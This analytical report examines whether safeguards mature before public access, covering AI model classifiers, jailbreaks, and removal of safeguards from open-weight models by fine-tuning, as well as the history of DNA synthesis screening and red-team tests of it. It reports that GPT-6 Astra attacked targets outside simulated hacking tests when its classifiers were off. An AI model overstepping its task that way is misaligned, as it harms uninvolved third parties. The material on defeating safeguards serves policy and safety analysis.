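Yet the government treated OpenAI more gently. It asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, and on 26 June OpenAI gave the model to a small group of trusted partners, but said it did not think such a process should become "the long-term default". It then released GPT-5.6 broadly, even though AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing. The news site Forkast calls this a "policy asymmetry" because those jailbreaks were potentially more severe than Fable 5's. OpenAI had at least blocked the jailbreaks it knew about before the broad release, while Amazon's researchers found theirs in a model that was already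 public. Even so, the government's response seems to have depended more on circumstances than on how strong the safeguards were.

Fable 5 returned after 19 days, with the new classifier in place. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce". This episode supports the causal reading of the claim better than the June launch does, because access stopped when a safeguard failed and resumed after Anthropic repaired it. But the government imposed the wait, and only on one company, while people could still use GPT-5.5.

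### What strict filters cost legitimate users

At launch, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Nearly all of those interruptions probably affected innocent people, because attackers are rare. For example, if one session in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and the safeguards trigger in 4% of sessions, then a million sessions include 100 from attackers and 40,000 that trigger the safeguards. Even if the safeguards catch all 100 of the attackers' sessions, the other 39,900 interruptions, or 99.75%, affect people who meant no harm.

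The filters also affected some users more than others, which an average does not show. Someone using Fable 5 to write business software would seldom have noticed them, while Opus 4.8 would have answered most of a biologist's questions about their own field. Getting an answer from Opus 4.8, a capable model, is less frustrating than a refusal, but the biologist had chosen Fable 5. After the Amazon report, Anthropic closed a minor gap by adding a classifier that raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, which made the product worse for ordinary programmers.

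The June shutdown did more harm because it also cut off Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given only to vetted defenders, not to the public. Some US organisations got it back after two weeks, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the other partners, including those abroad.

Monitoring also has a drawback. Some businesses insist that a host keep no record of their data, and the 30-day rule conflicted with that. Anthropic later developed a version of its monitoring that works on data stored in the customer's own systems, but this version was not yet available when the company released Mythos 5.2.

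Trusted access is meant to spare legitimate experts these problems. In June, Anthropic planned a programme for cybersecurity organisations but had no clear timeline, Axios reported. By the time of Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, both security teams and life scientists could apply to verification programmes. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so comparing their scores gives a rough idea of how much the safeguards reduce performance. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the average loss across science was small. Anthropic lists only Mythos 5.2's scores for hacking and protein design, where the filters matter most.

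Vetting works best for people who belong to a recognised organisation. An independent security researcher or the only IT worker at a small hospital may find it harder to qualify, though they may need the help more. Vetting also makes approved accounts a new target, because anyone who takes one over gets the model with those safeguards lifted.

### New models and the November pause

By the autumn, developers had to safeguard more models. In June, Anthropic had treated Opus 4.8 as weak enough to be allowed to answer requests that Fable 5 could not. Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5.5, tested without safeguards, scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench, the set of multi-stage attacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore also put the advanced hacking abilities of Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5 behind its verification programme.

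The abilities that the safeguards restrict were also becoming more dangerous. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, December 2026) describes attacks on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no planted path for the attacker, and its design had passed a security review. Both models still broke in. AISI had disabled their hacking safeguards, so the test measured how much damage a complete jailbreak could do, not how hard it would be to find one.

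The classifiers on these models also have to stop harmful actions that the user didn't ask for. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that when the institute gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking tests with its classifiers off, the model attacked targets outside the test more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 had. OpenAI designed the classifiers to block such actions. If they fail, a user running a legitimate security test could end up attacking somebody else.

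In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and called on developers to slow the growth of capabilities "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep pace with development.

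*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment. The company also planned to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it internally for research into more capable ones. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the training delay.

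The release pause is the best evidence yet for the causal reading. Anthropic named the safeguard it was missing, and it held back products less than two weeks after its shares began trading, when investors would have wanted new ones. The pause was intended partly to persuade lawmakers, but it still made the public wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) presented the company's voluntary steps as a demonstration of principles he wanted lawmakers to adopt.

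It also counts against the descriptive reading, at least in its simple form. In June, Anthropic thought its safeguards were robust enough for Fable 5, but by November it did not think its filters were good enough for the models that would come next. A control that is mature for one model may be inadequate for its successor, because the successor can do more harm if someone breaks through and more people will try. Developers therefore have to improve their safeguards for each generation, and whenever they fail to, the public may get a new model before its safeguards are ready.

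How long the public waits will depend on Anthropic's competitors. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's pause lasts longer than its lead, and a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker filters, the rival will decide when public access begins, as OpenAI did for network attacks in April. For now, each company can delay only its own models, but Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and would let governments pace development across the industry.

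## Can safeguards survive once anyone can download the model?

Some safeguards survive a download, but none of those described here has withstood a determined attacker. Refusal training is easy to remove. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is harder to undo, yet researchers spent only about $80 to restore what one filtered biology model lacked. Filtering also seems to work better for biology, where a model needs particular facts, than for hacking, which draws on ordinary programming skill. Moonshot AI removed hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, and the released model still solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own exploit test.

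### Why most protections lapse

A developer loses its monitoring, bans and filters once people run their own copies of a model, so the only remaining protection is whatever training has put into the weights. Refusal training is weak protection because it mostly changes how a model responds and leaves its knowledge in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that compared such changes to a thin wrapper around intact abilities. A little further training, known as fine-tuning, can therefore bring the old behaviour back, even by accident when a company adapts a model to its own documents.

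Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because the altered model can be copied as easily as the original. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) notes that "uncensored" versions of many open-weight models already circulate. An ordinary user can download one without knowing how to make it. To prevent mass access, a safeguard must therefore hold against the most skilled person willing to share the altered model.

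### Assuming that the safeguards will fail

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company instead tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

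They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general ability did not decline. They then trained it to do as well as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, using 264 challenges from security competitions.

The altered model improved substantially on many biology tests. It still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, and it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the company's four biology tests, by a point. It hardly improved at hacking. Like every other model in the study, it failed all the simulated network attacks unless the researchers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety group concluded that even this version did not reach the "High" risk level in either field.

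This is a sound way to decide on a release, because the decision doesn't depend on safeguards that attackers can remove. But it supports a release only while the model is too weak to be very dangerous. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods. They also warned that a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, could reach a dangerous level. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 took over a simulated company network without human help.

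### Leaving dangerous material out

An attacker can't uncover dangerous knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for terms from a list linked to biological weapons. Any document with two or more of them went to a classifier, which decided whether to keep it. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing that went into training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, about 8% to 9% of the total.

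They then asked the models questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. On one version of the test, the filtered models did no better than chance. They next attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning (a step is one update of the weights) on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times longer than models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not bring the knowledge back.

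Filtering caused no measurable loss of ability outside biology. That is encouraging, but these models were much weaker than the leading ones and had not been trained as chatbots, so filtering could reduce a commercial product's abilities more.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. They did well on questions when given a passage containing the answer, so a search engine might supply what filtering had removed. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the passage can also read it, so the model adds little. That is a good reply for a single fact but less convincing for a task that requires combining many sources, and Wallace and colleagues attributed most of their model's gains in biology to the browser and to the model no longer refusing requests.

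Ten thousand steps is also not many. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing. This assumes the attacker already has suitable text, which may be the larger obstacle. The text and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to assemble, and a truly dangerous collection would probably take more expertise.

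Filtering offers much less protection when the removed data is easy to get. Protein language models learn to fill in missing parts of proteins, much as a language model fills in missing words. Developers usually release these models openly, and some have left viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of five sizes with and without viral proteins.

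Filtering viral families out of the training data worked better as the models grew. From the smallest model to the largest, with 3 billion weights, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins. However, fine-tuning on the missing families restored almost all of the lost performance. Even for the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip and cost $47 to $79, with a small loss in performance on non-viral proteins. Because public databases contain many viral proteins, an attacker would not have to spend $200,000 on data.

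Merely reducing the amount of biology data may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved several of the biology datasets it used for gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial difference in biology between that model and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained on the full datasets.

### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers can also try to remove knowledge a model has already learned, which is called unlearning. One method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text while leaving the rest intact. Before any attack, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions in *Deep Ignorance*. It also stopped models from using dangerous passages supplied to them, so it complements filtering. But fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid it, and no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both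 fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to fix this weakness. The developer disturbs the model's internal workings during training, as an attacker might, and trains it to stay safe anyway. When O'Brien and colleagues added a form of this training to circuit breaking, the overall results were about the same as with circuit breaking alone. They did not try a better-known method because other researchers had found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent.

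Such methods have often proved weaker than claimed. According to *TamperBench* (2026), papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of attack steps, but the best defences last only several hundred when other researchers attack them. The inventors may have tried weaker attacks. *TamperBench* provides a common set of tests to make such claims comparable. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still treats data filtering, tamper-resistant training and realistic testing as unsolved problems.

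The most promising recent result comes from suppressing knowledge while the model is first learning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most heavily medical 20% of the training text. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed text. They counted how many tokens of medical text an attacker needed to bring the model up to the level of an unfiltered one.

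| Method, in a model with 1.03 billion weights | Medical tokens needed | Added error, general questions | Added error, biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.10 million | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| Filtering, then unlearning | 0.15 million | 0.16 | 1.13 |
| Filtering individual words | 0.23 million | 0.12 | 1.01 |
| Filtering with suppression | 2.09 million | 0.16 | 0.59 |

The error columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting the right answers. The attacker needed 20 times as much text against suppression as against document filtering, and suppression harmed performance in biology, the subject nearest to medicine, only slightly more than filtering did. That advantage was only threefold in a model one-ninth the size, so it might be even larger in a commercial model. But leading open-weight models are more than a thousand times larger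 than the biggest one in this experiment, which is too large a gap to extrapolate across safely.

A twentyfold increase also matters less when the starting point is so low. One way to judge these defences is to divide the tokens in an attack by the tokens the developer used to train the model:

attacker's share = tokens used in the attack / tokens used in the original training

| Experiment | Tokens in the attack | Original training | Attacker's share |
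|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 305 million | 550 billion | 0.06% |
| Maiwald and colleagues, largest model | Up to 1.3 billion | 315 billion | Up to 0.4% |
| Glarou and Jaggi, suppression | 2.09 million | About 21 billion | 0.01% |

The researchers used different tests of success, so we can't rank the methods by these percentages. But every attack used less than 0.5% as much text as the original training. Downloading the model is still by far the cheapest way for a determined attacker to get the ability.

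Maiwald and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training and deletes that part before release. The developer could keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced version. Someone with the right data could still try to teach the published version the deleted knowledge.

### Safeguards in released models

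In 2026 tests, Chinese open-weight models showed weak safeguards even before anyone altered the weights. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 hacking requests that each stated a malicious purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when testers used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused to build exploits in 10 tasks that stated no malicious purpose, in sessions of up to 300 turns. An attacker can leave out the purpose, so the refusals would mostly have stopped careless people.

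GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the US ones. CAISI left the model's refusal training in place, so the results are a lower bound on what an attacker could obtain.

GLM-5.2 did better at resisting hijacking, in which an outsider hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads for its user. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. This kind of protection is more likely to survive a download, because the person who runs the model benefits from it and has no reason to remove it. Users may want to remove safeguards against misuse, since those protect other people from the user.

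Kimi K3 had less protection against misuse. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI reported that its safeguards had not stopped it from attempting exploits or offensive operations. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*. The company could have withheld them in the four days after the report, but it released them on schedule. This is evidence against the claim that developers wait for safety techniques to mature before giving the public access, at least for this developer at that time.

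### What did Moonshot remove from Kimi K3.1 Pro?

Three months later, Moonshot AI took more care with a new model, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as Kimi K3 with substantially more training. The model got steadily better at hacking as that training increased. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the general programming tasks.

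It then tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's defences switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives these scores, all from Moonshot:

| Model | Tasks solved |
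|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cut | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

With the full extra training, the model would have scored 90.5%, which is 57.2 percentage points above Kimi K3's 33.3%. Moonshot's deliberate cut lowered the score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of that gain. The released model still scored 81.0%, or 47.7 points above Kimi K3.

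The cut looks somewhat smaller in percentage points than it was, because the unfiltered model was already near the top of the scale. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker could make up for much of this by trying more times. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, each would succeed about 43% of the time with the released model and 54% with the unfiltered one. Five attempts with the released model would then work more often than three with the unfiltered one. Real flaws differ in difficulty, so some might take many more attempts or be beyond the released model altogether.

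Moonshot aimed only to avoid publishing weights that would push hacking ability beyond what already existed, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The company also said that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, filtering kept the released model from beating DeepSeek's, which the unfiltered version would have done. But this rule ties the release of weights to what competitors have already released. It allows open-weight models to become more dangerous every few months, provided that closed ones do so first, whether or not anyone has a working control.

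Safety may not have been the only motive. A week before the launch, China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools, and the draft was still open for comment.

TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face. 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, reports that the model ranked first among open-weight models and 13th overall in Agent Arena, an outside test of general ability that draws on more than 17,500 sessions with real users. That ranking gives little information about the model's hacking ability. Outsiders can now run their own hacking tests on the released model, but to measure the effect of the cut they would also need the unfiltered version.

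It is unclear how difficult it would be to restore the hacking ability that Moonshot left out. Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training, so K3.1 Pro started with everything that Kimi K3 had learned. Z.ai made its large advance in hacking between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 through later training alone, which suggests that a strong developer could restore the ability. OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss better at hacking and didn't improve it much, which suggests that this isn't easy for everyone. But an attacker may not need to restore anything, because the released model already solves four tasks in five.

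### Does filtering suit biology better than hacking?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of the documents, but fails for general tendencies. For example, other researchers had filtered out toxic text, and some of the resulting models were easier to manipulate in certain ways.

Many of the skills that make a model good at hacking are general. Writing an exploit takes some specialised knowledge, but the model also has to read unfamiliar code, work out why an attempt failed and keep going for hours. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss failed at hacking mostly because of ordinary problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon. A developer that fixes those problems for its customers also makes the model better at hacking. The K3.1 Pro comparison supports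 this, because most of the new hacking ability remained after Moonshot removed the security data. Removing the rest might have required making the model worse at programming, one of its main selling points.

In biology, a developer can withhold more without making the product much less useful, since few customers need detailed knowledge of dangerous viruses. The experiments on filtering support this, but they don't establish that filtering would stop someone from making a weapon, because they used harmless substitutes and small models. The effect was also uneven. In the largest protein model, most of the loss in ability to predict mutations came from one family of viruses, and some other families showed almost no loss. A model may learn enough from permitted material to make good predictions about what its developer left out.

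Filtering hacking data also harms defenders more than filtering biology data does. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that defenders gain more from capable models because they outnumber attackers, have more computing power and control the software under attack. Saxe also argues that attackers can retrain an open-weight model, while many defenders will use it without retraining it. Saxe is probably too confident that defenders will move quickly, since many organisations take months to repair known flaws. But a hospital's IT staff may well need a working exploit to test whether a flaw threatens their network, and they would seldom need help designing a biological virus.

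## Did DNA synthesis spread before screening worked?

DNA synthesis spread long before screening worked. By 2002, scientists could build a virus from DNA ordered from companies. The industry did not agree on common screening rules until 2009, and in a test published in 2024, 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised pieces of the 1918 influenza virus. As of December 2026, no country legally required every company to screen its orders. Yet no known mass-casualty attack has used ordered DNA. The difficulty of the laboratory work and the small number of attempts probably explain this better than screening does.

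### What screening checks

DNA is a string of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, whose order carries the instructions for making proteins. A synthesis company makes DNA to order. The customer sends a sequence, pays by the base and receives the DNA in the post. Some companies sell whole genes, and many sell only short single strands, called oligonucleotides. Researchers use both to study diseases and develop vaccines and drugs.

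Companies can screen both the sequence and the customer. Software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known organisms and flags it if it resembles a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The software also works out which protein the DNA would produce, because different sequences can produce the same protein. To screen the customer, the company checks the buyer's identity. If the software has flagged the order, staff also ask what the buyer wants it for. They can then fill the order, refuse it or report it to the police.

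The software raises many false alarms, partly because dangerous organisms have harmless relatives. Vaccinia, the virus in the smallpox vaccine, is closely related to the smallpox virus. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a study of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, in which an average of 34% of results wrongly pointed to a pathogen or toxin. A person therefore has to examine the flagged orders, which makes screening expensive.

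### From the first synthetic virus to voluntary screening

Har Gobind Khorana's research group made the first artificial gene in 1970. The first synthetic virus came 32 years later, when a team at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made poliovirus that paralysed or killed mice. This changed the debate, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), because the team needed only a published sequence and short pieces of DNA that companies already sold. Biologists had known since 1981 that DNA copied from poliovirus could produce the virus, but they had needed a sample of the virus to copy.

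Some screening existed by then. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Blue Heron Biotech, a DNA synthesis company founded in 1999, agreed to test a program that compared orders with the US government's list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. In 2004 George Church, a biologist at Harvard, proposed that every synthesis company screen its orders. He also wanted licences for synthesis machines and their chemicals, and a clearinghouse that would look for related orders placed with different companies.

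In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* tested a DNA supplier's checks by ordering a piece of the smallpox virus's DNA under an invented company name. The supplier sent it to a house in London. The piece had 78 of the virus's 185,000 or so bases, about 0.04%, and scientists had helped to choose one that was as harmless as possible, so the order brought nobody close to having smallpox. The newspaper found that many companies did not screen orders, or did so only sometimes. They also did not screen pieces this short, because short pieces set off too many false alarms.

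Blue Heron and six other companies formed a consortium that summer. They wanted to prevent both misuse and badly written laws. In 2004 Congress had made it a crime, with a minimum sentence of 25 years, to make smallpox virus without permission. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the vaccine, and companies feared that they could commit a felony by filling an ordinary order. The consortium depended on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

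The companies then argued about how much screening to pay for. A group of German firms wanted an expert to examine suspicious matches. In the summer of 2009, two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster and cheaper system in which software would check orders against a list of dangerous sequences, with no human review. Critics said that many firms already did better, and the two companies had dropped the plan by September. In November they joined three others to found the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), whose rules kept the stricter standard of expert review although no law required it.

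In October 2010 the US government published its own guidance, also voluntary. It asked companies to detect dangerous sequences of 200 bases or more in double-stranded DNA. It left out oligonucleotides because pathogens were harder to build from them. A company could have followed this guidance and still filled the *Guardian*'s order. The government did not recommend screening for sequences that short until 2023.

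### Falling prices made screening harder to afford

The price of DNA fell, but the cost of an expert's time did not. Suppose, for illustration, that a company sells a gene of 1,000 bases and spends $50 investigating the order. The investigation takes 5% of the sale price at $1 a base, and half of it at 10 cents a base. By 2009 the IASB, the German firms' association, had found that human review was expensive for a business with shrinking margins. When the US government asked for comments in 2020, companies and other respondents said that screening had become a much larger share of the total cost.

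A company that skips screening can therefore charge less than one that screens. The US policy of November 2026 acknowledges that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anthropic gave a similar reason for dropping its pledge to pause AI development.

Yet voluntary screening survived. In 2015 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute found that most companies were following the US guidance. Epstein and colleagues point out that companies have a reason to be careful, because the whole industry would suffer if someone used synthetic DNA in an attack. Free screening software has also become available, including SecureDNA, whose developers began work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019. It encrypts both the order and the list of dangerous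 sequences, so customers can keep their designs secret and nobody can use the list as a guide to making weapons. But companies still have to pay staff to follow up on the orders the software flags.

The remaining gap in screening is mostly among smaller companies. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that by 2024 the major suppliers commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Consistent screening by the largest companies is not enough, because a buyer they refuse can try another supplier.

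### Can screening withstand an attack?

The strongest evidence that companies' screening was immature comes from a test by Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt at MIT. They ordered DNA that a laboratory could have used to rebuild the 1918 influenza virus. The US government restricts that virus, so companies should flag an undisguised order for its genome. The researchers disguised their orders so that no piece was identical to the DNA of a restricted pathogen. According to *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, the buyer was a fictitious organisation with no laboratory.

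| Companies | Tested | Supplied the DNA | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGSC members | 13 | 12 | 92% |
| Others | 25 | 24 | 96% |
| All | 38 | 36 | 95% |

The IGSC called the study misleading, saying that the companies knew the orders were connected with prominent MIT laboratories and that its members had screened both the sequences and the customer correctly. If so, the test is weaker evidence about what a stranger could have bought, since screening is supposed to let real researchers through. But the IGSC's reply doesn't show that members would have refused someone else. The test also exposed a weakness in the rules, which need to change if a company can follow them and still send out these pieces.

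A second team, led by Microsoft researchers, tested the screening software itself. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Wittmann and colleagues used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, changing their sequences in ways that would probably leave the proteins working. Software that looks for similar sequences can miss such versions. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that AI-designed versions of certain proteins escaped at least one screening tool in every case. Wittmann's team then developed a patch, after which the software flagged 97% of the redesigned versions.

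That is a large improvement, though an attacker could submit many designs, hoping one would be among the 3% that get through. Repeated attempts are riskier here than with a downloaded AI model, because each flagged order could lead to a report to the FBI. The attacker also wouldn't know which designs would still work as toxins.

In 2026 the same researchers tested four patched tools on fragments of redesigned proteins. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* reports that two of the tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 bases, and that upgrades improved the other two. The best software could therefore do more than the US government had asked for in 2024. Tools that look for exact copies do even better. *ADAPT* calls such detection largely solved for known viruses, except for very short sequences, but says bacteria are harder because scientists know less about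 what their genes do.

These software tests are more encouraging than the MIT test, but a mature control needs more than good software. The tests don't show whether a company has installed the latest version, whether its staff investigate the alarms, or whether they would notice a fake customer. Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 screening companies and found that the sensitivity of screening varied between companies, which they attributed to a lack of standard oversight.

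The attacks are also improving. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report that screening only gene-length orders is no longer sufficient because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They also think that more capable AI agents could make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches. Screening that worked well in 2010 would therefore not have been mature in 2026.

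### Twenty years from recommendation to requirement

In December 2006, a US government advisory board recommended that researchers with federal funding should have to buy DNA from companies that screen. The government tried for years to achieve this through voluntary guidance. The 2023 guidance covered single-stranded DNA and RNA, lowered the minimum length for screening to 50 bases, and included dangerous sequences from organisms that the law did not restrict.

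The US government moved to require screening only when it became concerned about AI. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, called for a framework that would tie research funding to screening. The White House published the framework in April 2024 and revised it in September. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers would have to buy synthetic DNA from companies that declared they met the framework's standards. Nobody had yet set up a way to check those declarations.

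President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. On 5 May, nine days after the buying rule was due to start, he signed another executive order telling officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. He also asked for a plan to extend screening to buyers without federal money. Officials missed both deadlines, and Epstein and colleagues found that some researchers no longer knew which guidance applied.

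The White House finally issued a new policy on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. It is much stricter than the framework it replaced:

- Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from approved suppliers.
- These suppliers must check their customers and submit every order of 50 bases or more to a screening service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified.
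- NIST will test both screening services and suppliers with simulated attacks.
- Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

The third requirement matters most for maturity because it replaces companies' own declarations with tests. But the policy takes effect in stages and won't be fully in force until October 2027, almost 21 years after the advisory board's recommendation. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomed the move to verified screening but pointed out that NIST has a lot to do in little time and may not get the funding.

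Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that do not screen. Only Congress can close that gap permanently. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced on 29 January 2026, would require every supplier selling to US customers to screen. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the bill also provides for audits and simulated attacks. Large synthesis companies have endorsed a rule for the whole market, which would stop rivals from undercutting them. By mid-November, neither this bill nor a similar one in the House had become law, and NTI was urging Congress to pass a combined version early in its next term.

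Other governments have not gone further:

| Place | Measure | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Screening guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary |
| EU | Proposed law for all sellers, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Bill to require screening | Stalled |
| China | No national guidance | Some large companies belong to the IGSC |
| California | Law on purchasing by the state university system | In effect |

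*AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, written earlier in 2026, says that no country had enacted a law requiring gene synthesis companies to screen. The November policy didn't change that, because it is a condition of federal funding and a later administration can revise it.

A rule for all US sales would still affect foreign companies, which would have to screen orders to sell to US customers. Those customers buy about 30% to 40% of the world's synthetic DNA. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. The November policy will affect fewer orders because it applies only to buyers with federal funding.

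### Machines that avoid the mail-order check

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory print its own DNA without ordering it from a company, so there may be nobody to check what is made. In this respect, buying a machine is like downloading an AI model. The 2023 US guidance asked manufacturers to check buyers, build screening into their machines and track the machines, but commenters pointed out that a manufacturer would have to track each one for its whole life, even after a resale.

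The new US policy requires approved benchtop synthesisers to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. If this restriction works, the machines will be easier to control than open-weight models, since nobody has built a safeguard into a model's weights that stops a determined user. The machines also need chemicals, and in 2004 Church wanted those chemicals to be licensed.

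But the policy came after many machines were in use. 王 reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that it covers only new machines. It encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. Monrad and colleagues consider secure machines necessary for their plans and say that, as far as they know, nobody works on securing them full time.

DNA also moves between laboratories and through non-profit repositories that keep and distribute samples. Screening guidance has traditionally not covered these transfers. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* summarises discussions in which experts generally supported checking who receives DNA from potential pandemic viruses, even when it was not synthesised to order. Academics already check informally before sharing materials, but these checks are hard to measure.

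### When did screening mature?

DNA screening passed the three tests of a mature control to very different degrees:

| Date | Does it exist? | Does it hold under attack? | Is it in force everywhere? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002, first synthetic virus | At a few companies | No known test | No |
| 2006, *Guardian* order | At some companies | No | No |
| 2009–10, IGSC and US guidance | Yes | Not for short orders | No |
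| 2024, MIT results published | Yes | No, though the IGSC disputes the test | No |
| 2025–26, patched software | Yes | Software much better, company checks uncertain | No |
| October 2027, US policy in full force | Yes | Depends on NIST's tests | Only for US federally funded buyers |

If the capability is buying a dangerous virus's DNA without being vetted, the public had it by 2006 at the latest. There was still no mature control in December 2026, so safety was already more than 20 years behind access. Software that recognises known viruses arrived after a much shorter delay. Getting every company to use such software took much longer than inventing it, and the first US tests of whether suppliers comply are still to come.

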